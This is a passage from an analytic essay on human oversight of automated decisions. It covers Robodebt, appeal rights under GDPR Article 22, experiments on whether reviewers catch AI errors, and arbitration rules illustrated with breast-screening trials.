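According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the department stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began. In 2020 the government apologised, cancelled debts and settled a class action. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, then examined the scheme. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described dishonesty and collusion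 to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

Robodebt supports Green's view that an institution should justify a system before using it. A caseworker with the payslips could have corrected one woman's debt, but not the rule that produced it. If the justification had included testing the rule on a few hundred old cases with known fortnightly earnings, it would probably have exposed the problem at once.

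The scheme also shows how the approval stage can fail. LSJ reports that the proposal put to Cabinet did not disclose the averaging, so ministers approved the scheme without knowing its main flaw. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include the legal advice on that question. But better information might not be enough. Holmes called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism", and an electorate that believes most claimants cheat might knowingly approve a harsh system. Majority approval therefore can't replace legal limits and individual appeals.

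The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*. They include a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the algorithms and a body to audit them. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation of six people the inquiry had referred to it. That month, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions.

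American rules might not cover a similar scheme. OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule. A buyer would do better to decide which systems need a justification based on how they affect people rather than on the technique they use.

### Appeal by the person affected

An appeal lets the person affected disagree with the system, even if the reviewer did not. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation can make a fully automated decision with serious effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

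The EU's Court of Justice applied this to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the lending decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

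The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that a bank employee made the final refusal. The score still fell under Article 22 despite the employee's involvement.

Software vendors may be less exposed to the ruling than they fear. SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, but when a vendor runs a product on a bank's instructions, the bank is usually responsible. Verfassungsblog (2023) also stresses that the ruling depends on the finding about refusals. If a bank's staff often approved applicants with low scores, a court might decide differently.

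That gives a lender an incentive to try to escape Article 22 by having its staff disagree with the score more often, whether or not they are right. Green makes the same criticism of guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of automation.

M-25-21 requires US agencies to offer human review and appeal only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, and they can adapt an existing appeals process to do this. The government's personnel office, OPM, takes the view in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that the output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone is not enough. Still, a job applicant could lose this particular right of appeal because of a review that nobody has tested for accuracy.

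### What an appeal needs, and what it cannot count

A person can contest a decision only if they know why the organisation made it. A claimant who is told only that her score was 412 has nothing to answer, but if she is told that the organisation found no income for May and June, she can send a hospital letter explaining the gap. The buyer therefore needs a system that can report which facts counted against someone, and the vendor's permission to share those facts with that person.

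The buyer also needs a record of the data, the system's version and output, and what the reviewer did. It should keep this record for as long as the person can appeal or the buyer can reopen the case.

The person who hears the appeal must be free to ignore the score, accept new evidence and change the result. They also need a way to report a faulty rule to someone who can change it. The Robodebt inquiry recommended this for significant tribunal decisions. It also recommended that debt recovery stop while someone disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue. Otherwise a person could borrow money to pay the debt and then win the appeal.

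Green points out that appeals put the work on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an institution makes few errors. Suppose a department refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If one in ten of those 1,000 claimants appeals and 80 of the 100 appeals succeed, successful appeals amount to 0.8 per cent of refusals, although the true error rate is 10 per cent. A longer appeal form could halve the rate of successful appeals without preventing any errors.

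The success rate of appeals is no better a measure. If 450 of the 9,000 people the department rightly refused also appeal and lose, appellants win 80 cases out of 550, or about 15 per cent. That figure changes with who decides to appeal, even when the system stays the same. Appeals also miss mistakes in the claimant's favour, because hardly anyone contests a payment that is too high. To measure the error rate, the department needs random audits, as it would if the system decided alone.

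Appeals are better for showing what kind of error the system makes. A ruling against income averaging counts as one lost case among 13,000 decisions that year, but its reasoning applied to every debt the department had calculated the same way.

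## Whether people can tell when the system is wrong

An appeal comes after the decision, so an organisation would rather have its reviewers catch errors before then. People who want a human in charge of every decision expect reviewers to do this fairly often, while Green and the supporters of delegation doubt it. Many experiments bear on the question, but most measure only how well a person and a system score together, so the reader has to infer whether the person noticed the system's errors.

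### The pooled experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how people, the AI and the two together performed. On average, the two together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Here *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair would score 2.3 points below the better of the two alone.

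Human-AI pairs did worse than the better performer by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but this estimate is based on only 34 results and the true figure could be zero. The loss is more relevant to most buyers of AI decision systems, because approving a claim or reading a scan is a choice between options.

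Whether the person or the AI is stronger alone matters even more. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. Lehner and colleagues suspected something similar of expert systems in the 1980s.

One of the pooled studies used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people using the AI 69 per cent. Someone who switched to the AI's answer at random on 78 per cent of disagreements would also score 69 per cent, so this result is no evidence that people could tell when the AI was wrong. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored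 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and people using the AI 90 per cent. Switching at random could not have raised their score above 81 per cent, so they must have been telling good answers from bad.

This is awkward for buyers, who usually want a system because it predicts better than their staff. But the average result is a poor guide to how any one purchase will turn out. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and only some of that variation is explained by the type of task and by whether the people or the system performed better.

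The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for the studies, read them and extract the figures. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall is no smaller than in the older experiments, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to say that it has grown. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but their direction matches the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

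A person and a system together can score below the system alone even if the person is quite good at spotting the system's errors, as the thousand-case example showed. Studies that record individual decisions give better evidence of how well people spot errors.

### Professionals who knew the system might discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). It first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they received money and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used each person's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

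In the summer of 2023, 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some had the fair AI, some had the generic AI and some had no AI. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They also told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People who received this warning followed the generic AI about as readily as others followed the fair one. Neither AI had much influence. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, people picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This was still enough to change who benefited. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI, they no longer did, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. People's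 stated preferences for one kind of applicant affected their choices just as much with either AI as without.

In the workshops and interviews that followed, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the system. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, European Commission, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

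That seems right, but the experiment was a hard test for reviewers. The generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one, so people who ignored the warning were doing what the researchers paid them to do. The reviewers also had no information of their own to check the advice against. The researchers deliberately gave the AI only information that the professionals would also see, according to the conference paper on the experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). A caseworker with a hospital letter in the file is in a better position to check the advice. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a warning on the screen will meet the AI Act's concern about automation bias.

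### Physicians with wrong advice

Medicine has the best trials of professionals who receive wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

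Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier or harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

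Physicians who received flawed recommendations in half their cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received only correct ones scored 84.9 per cent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably nearer 28 points. Only part of this loss is automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. A physician who spotted and rejected all three errors would still have had less help. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the loss came from being misled.

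Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the system's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

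Chanda and colleagues used the same two measures of reliance as the thousand-case example. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where only they were right (*s* = 0.65) and switched to CORA's in 110 of the 171 where only CORA was right (*r* = 0.64). They could therefore tell good advice from bad about as well as the better reviewer in the example. But they also kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, about twice as often as they kept a right answer when CORA was wrong. The counts imply that CORA alone would have been right in about 87 per cent of the same decisions, nearly five percentage points more than the physicians who used it.

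Physicians looked for support in CORA's sources to tell good advice from bad, but this failed when a wrong answer came with a plausible source. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted its right answers 77 per cent of the time and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one 65 per cent of the time. When they saw no support, the figures were 34 and 8 per cent. Looking for support was a sensible strategy, since CORA was right on 93 per cent of questions where most physicians saw support and on 66 per cent of the others. The 65 per cent comes from only 23 decisions, and the study did not assign sources at random, so these may simply have been the hardest errors to detect.

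A reviewer who checks everything on the screen can still miss what the system left out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with tests from 2026) examined AI advice on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. In a randomised part of the study, 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. They did better with AI, but they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and still scored below many AI systems alone. Plans that added the missing recommendations to the physicians' own would have scored higher than either. A buyer worried about over-reliance might therefore underestimate how much these physicians lost by leaving out good advice.

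### Child-welfare staff who caught the errors

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. A model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, but a software fault miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares these scores with the correct ones, which the researchers calculated later. Staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

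These hotline staff had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, whereas the model worked from administrative records. They could also look up the family's history themselves, so they could notice when a faulty input had produced a score that didn't match the records. The finding comes from their ordinary work on cases involving real children, so the usual objection that experiments are artificial does not apply.

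This evidence has limits. The fault did not occur at random, and a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. Staff might have found it harder to spot an error if the model had worked properly but misjudged a family. A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), supports a favourable view of the staff. It found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 under the model alone. The judges Green studied, by contrast, used their discretion in ways that hurt Black defendants.

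Together, these studies suggest that people catch errors when they have evidence about the case that does not come from the system. The hotline staff had such evidence, as does the caseworker with the hospital letter, but the bank and personnel staff had none. The radiologists could look at the mammogram themselves, but they believed the AI had too. The studies are very different and nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it also fits the radiology experiment, in which the clinical history reduced errors and the AI's predictions did not.

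### Stated confidence

Many vendors offer screens designed to help reviewers. The simplest design shows how confident the system is in each answer, so that reviewers can focus on doubtful cases. As with the thresholds in READY, this helps only if the system makes more errors when its confidence is low and the reviewer does better than the system on those cases.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence led them to follow it more when that confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The people and the model tended to find the same cases hard, so a person who rejected a doubtful prediction had no better one to replace it. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) likewise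 found that displaying confidence made no significant difference across the experiments they pooled.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, had a better result. It gave 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a traffic light and a percentage. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

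The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from families other than ChatGPT's, so the physicians were getting a second opinion. It may have helped because it gave them information independent of the first answer. But other models will probably spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one a language model has made by itself, because they might well have made the same error. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so a buyer can't tell whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

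### What users think a language model knows

Users of a language model often see no confidence figure and judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's answers to test questions and estimate how likely each was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers.

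People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Changing the wording so that explanations sounded unsure where the model was unsure reduced the overestimation and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

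A buyer can reasonably ask a vendor for wording like this, and the vendor can often supply it without retraining the model. This wording will not help with errors the model makes confidently. People in this study also judged answers to exam-style questions, often on subjects they knew little about. A dermatologist or an experienced caseworker would have more knowledge to check a fluent paragraph against, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that professional knowledge protects people only partly.

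### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer check the system's reasons and reject the answer if the reasons are bad. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. People did better with its help, but no better when they saw explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

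Clinicians seem to react similarly. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that pictures showing what the AI based its advice on did not remove the effect.

Results have been more mixed since the arrival of language models, which can explain themselves in ordinary sentences. In the most detailed trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's output, including its natural errors, in one of three formats.

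| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

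The ranges depend on whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. That seems right in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists chose from the list even when the answer was missing, perhaps because they thought it covered every possibility.

The case for showing the reasoning is weaker when the comparison is with showing only the diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They did better mainly because they accepted more of the right ones, and GPT-4 was also right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the output was correct. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where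 the output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, although this excluded many of the cases where AI made the most difference. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

*AutoAnalysis* supports the same conclusion. People gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but the gain was measured against people working alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that studies with explanations may differ from other studies in other ways. Explanations may well be worth having, but there is much less evidence that they help reviewers catch errors.

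The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence. If a system highlights the words that influenced its output, the reviewer learns little about whether the output is right. If it states that a claimant had no income in May and June, the caseworker can check those months in the file and find the letter. In the CORA study, however, physicians had sources to check, and some of those sources still misled them. Reasons that reviewers can check against the facts of the case seem safer than reasons they can check only against more text chosen by the system.

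### Answering first and other forced pauses

People who see an answer straight away may never think the problem through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to prevent this. In their experiment, 199 people had to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal. Some gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People who generally enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a buyer who asks staff which design they prefer may choose one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

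Answering first may also make people too attached to their own answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses when they came early but did little once the physician had formed a view. If answering first raised *s* from 0.3 to 0.6 but lowered *r* from 0.7 to 0.5 in the thousand-case example, the reviewer would catch 30 more of the system's errors but also keep 30 more of their own. The score would stay at 700 + 60 + 75 = 835.

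Newer trials with language models have not clearly shown whether it is better for physicians to see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but working with the AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. In the CORA study, all the physicians answered before seeing CORA's answer, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 answers on which they were right and CORA was wrong.

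First answers are still worth asking for, because the buyer needs them to measure *s* and *r*. They also show which cases deserve a longer look. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 claims takes more than eight hours of staff time and produces no such record. Giving a first answer adds little work if the caseworker is supposed to read the file anyway.

### Training on known errors

General advice to be careful does not help a reviewer tell which answers are wrong. Training reviewers on the system's actual errors could help, because it might teach them where errors occur, such as on handwritten claims, and what they look like.

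The evidence for this is old and limited. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. The aid was a simple program that rarely failed, and a language model can be wrong in many more ways.

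The trial in Pakistan does not show whether training helps, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. Their 20 hours of general training did not make them immune to wrong advice, but they might have done worse without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study, cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they also receive AI training. However, trained physicians might benefit more because they take up more of the good advice, even if they catch no more errors.

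When errors cluster in one kind of case, a rule can send those cases to people, as in the earlier example. Training is more useful for errors that a rule cannot identify, and the buyer has to repeat it when an update changes what the system gets wrong.

### What to ask of an interface

The evidence for each of these designs is too weak for a buyer to accept a vendor's word that it makes people better at spotting errors. But the buyer can ask for a few cheap things that fit the research.

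The most important requirement is access to evidence that the system did not use. The reviewer should be able to open the original papers from the same screen, and each reason the system gives should link to the fact in the file that it is based on. The system should be able to hide its output until the reviewer has answered, at least on a random sample of cases. Any confidence figure should come with results from the buyer's own cases showing how often the system was right at each level. In a product built on a language model, the wording should become less certain as the confidence figure falls. For open-ended work such as treatment plans, the system could also list the recommendations that the reviewer left out, since the physicians with GPT-5.4 lost so much by omitting them.

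The buyer should also be able to turn each of these features on and off. It can then compare screens in the acceptance test and choose between them by counting right and wrong overrides, rather than by how helpful staff find them.

Most of the remaining doubt concerns ordinary work, where errors arise naturally and reviewers see the same system every day. A randomised trial in a working office could address it. The office would randomly assign reviewers to different screens and give some the whole file and others only the data the system used. This would test whether independent evidence lets people catch errors. A panel would decide the right answers, and the office would record how often each group corrected the system's errors and how often it changed the system's right answers to wrong ones.

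A large buyer could run such a trial. If reviewers now catch 40 per cent of the system's errors, the buyer needs about 385 errors in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent. If the system is wrong on 15 per cent of claims, each group needs roughly 2,570 claims, or more if some reviewers are much better than others. A department that decides 100,000 claims a year receives enough for two groups in under three weeks. It should still run the trial for several months, because people may pay more attention to a new screen than to a familiar one.

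## Who should prevail when the person and the system disagree

A reviewer who believes the system is wrong may be mistaken, so an organisation needs a rule for whose answer counts. In the thousand-case example, the caseworker and the system disagree on 250 claims, of which the system gets 150 right and the caseworker 100. A rule for disagreements does not apply to the 50 claims that both get wrong, so no such rule can get more than 950 claims right.

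| Rule | What it needs | Right answers out of 1,000 | Extra work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's first answer stands | Time and authority to decide | 800 | None | Wastes the 150 answers that only the system gets right |
| The system's answer stands | Test results from the buyer's own cases | 850 | None | Wastes the 100 answers that only the person gets right |
| The more confident side decides | Confidence figures that mean the same for both | 875, if the side that is right is more confident in 70% of disagreements | A confidence figure for each answer | An overconfident side wins too often |
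| Another person arbitrates | An arbiter whose mistakes differ from the first person's | 900 if the arbiter is right on 80% of disagreements, 850 if on 60% | 250 reviews | The arbiter repeats the first person's mistakes |
| Person and system exchange reasons, then the person decides again | Reasons that the person can check against the file | 865, if the person reconsiders as well as the better reviewer in the example | A discussion of 250 claims | The more persuasive side wins |

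If the caseworker's first answer always stands, the department gets the same 800 right answers it would have got without buying the system. But always using the system's answer means the caseworker's 200 hours of reading don't affect any decisions, so the department might as well let the system decide alone.

The staff time arbitration takes to prevent each error depends on how the department decides claims now. At 12 minutes each, 250 reviews take 50 hours. If caseworkers now decide every claim, an arbiter who is right on 80 per cent of disputes adds 100 right answers for those 50 hours. If the system now decides alone, the same arbiter adds only 50, and a caseworker must also read the claims first. This brings the total to 250 hours, or five hours for each error prevented.

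The confidence rule, under which the more confident party prevails, needs no second reviewer, but the two confidence figures must be comparable. Suppose a caseworker reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time, while the system reports 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time. The caseworker would win every such dispute, even though the system is right more often. The buyer can correct for this by replacing each stated figure with how often that party's past answers at that confidence level were right.

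### How good the arbiter has to be

In the example, the system is right on 60 per cent of the disagreements, so an arbiter has to beat that figure to improve on the system alone. A second caseworker who is right on 80 per cent of all claims may not manage this, because disputed claims are not typical. If the second caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the second will be right on 80 per cent of disputes too, and the score is 900. If the two make exactly the same mistakes, the second always sides with the first and the score falls back to 800. More realistically, the second might be right on 85 per cent of the claims that the first gets right and 60 per cent of those the first gets wrong, which is still 80 per cent overall. The second would then settle 85 + 90 = 175 disputes correctly, for a score of 875.

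A more accurate system needs a more accurate arbiter. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, a caseworker is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the system is right in 83 per cent of their disagreements. An arbiter who decides 80 per cent of those disagreements correctly would therefore produce worse results than always following the system.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied this kind of arbitration in detail. A person and a machine decide separately, and if they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *q* the chance that the machine is. If all mistakes are independent, then

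accuracy = *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*

people consulted per case = 2 − [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.85, the tree is right in 91.2 per cent of cases and requires an average of 1.29 people per case. A majority vote that adds a third person only when the first two disagree is right in 89.6 per cent of cases and requires an average of 2.32. The tree's accuracy is higher here than arbitration's in the thousand-case example because independent mistakes would coincide on only 30 of the thousand claims, instead of 50.

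Berger and colleagues then applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It beat the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six. The remaining argument for the tree is accountability, because at least one person has approved every final decision.

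The researchers simulated arbitration in these datasets by combining answers that people had given separately, so the second person did not know that the case was in dispute or who had said what. A real arbiter often knows both, and may prefer to back a colleague.

The tree also lets an organisation choose which kind of error it would rather make. If it sets the machine to flag every scan, a scan counts as clear only when both people clear it. If it sets the machine to flag none, both people must flag a scan before the patient is called back. Settings in between trade missed tumours against false alarms. A vote among three people is harder to adjust in this way.

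### What breast-screening panels did with the AI's flags

Many breast-screening programmes already have two people read each mammogram and a panel settle the doubtful ones, so they offer good field evidence on arbitration. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, which enrolled women from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently. Any flag sent the case to a consensus discussion. Replacing one of the radiologists with the AI would have raised cancer detection by 4 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

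Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, examined how the discussion treated flags from different readers among the 54,991 women.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled for more tests | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
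| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

The panels recalled women three times as often on a lone radiologist's flag as on a lone AI flag, yet the AI's flags led to the discovery of twice as many cancers from about the same number of cases. The panels presumably recalled the most suspicious of the women whom only the AI had flagged, so the 22 per cent cancer rate among the 86 they recalled would not apply to the 1,800 they dismissed. The trial's figures don't show how many of those 1,800 had cancer, so they don't establish that the panels should have recalled far more of them.

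A British study with more than three years of follow-up comes closer to an answer. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader with an AI made by Google, where several of the researchers worked. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then decided the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration.

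The pairs correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it by the next screening round. The original screening had missed most of these cancers. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4 per cent of the cancers that later caused symptoms between screenings. After arbitration, the figure was 8.8 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for two human readers. Arbitration therefore removed most of the false alarms, but also most of the AI's advantage in early detection.

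Not all 93 were clear mistakes by the arbiters. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a recall might not have found the tumour. In another 24, it had marked only the right place. The readers could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI did not use. Such independent evidence ought to help, but an unchanged image may also have wrongly reassured them.

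Using the AI halved the number of first readings and raised the number of arbitrations by 53 per cent. Warren and colleagues put the saving in reading time at 40 per cent, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On that assumption, their own counts give about 34 per cent, close to the 32 per cent in a related study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Estimates from old scans may also be optimistic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that such simulations can understate how many cases will need arbitration.

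In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept both radiologists and sent mammograms flagged by the AI to the panel even when both radiologists had cleared them. Among 15,356 women, this found 10 cancers in addition to the 105 found through the radiologists' flags. The panel discussed 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, with 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI found more cancers than the average radiologist, but it missed 13, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, so letting its answer prevail over the radiologists' would have been a poor rule.

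### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Two rows of the ScreenTrustCAD table cover cases flagged by two of the three readers (two radiologists and the AI). When both radiologists flagged a case and the AI did not, 629 flags led to 9 cancer diagnoses. When the AI and only one radiologist flagged it, 632 flags led to 61. One likely explanation is that radiologists look for the same signs and are misled by the same ones, so a second radiologist's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Berger and colleagues similarly found that people's answers resembled other people's more than the machine's in five of their six datasets.

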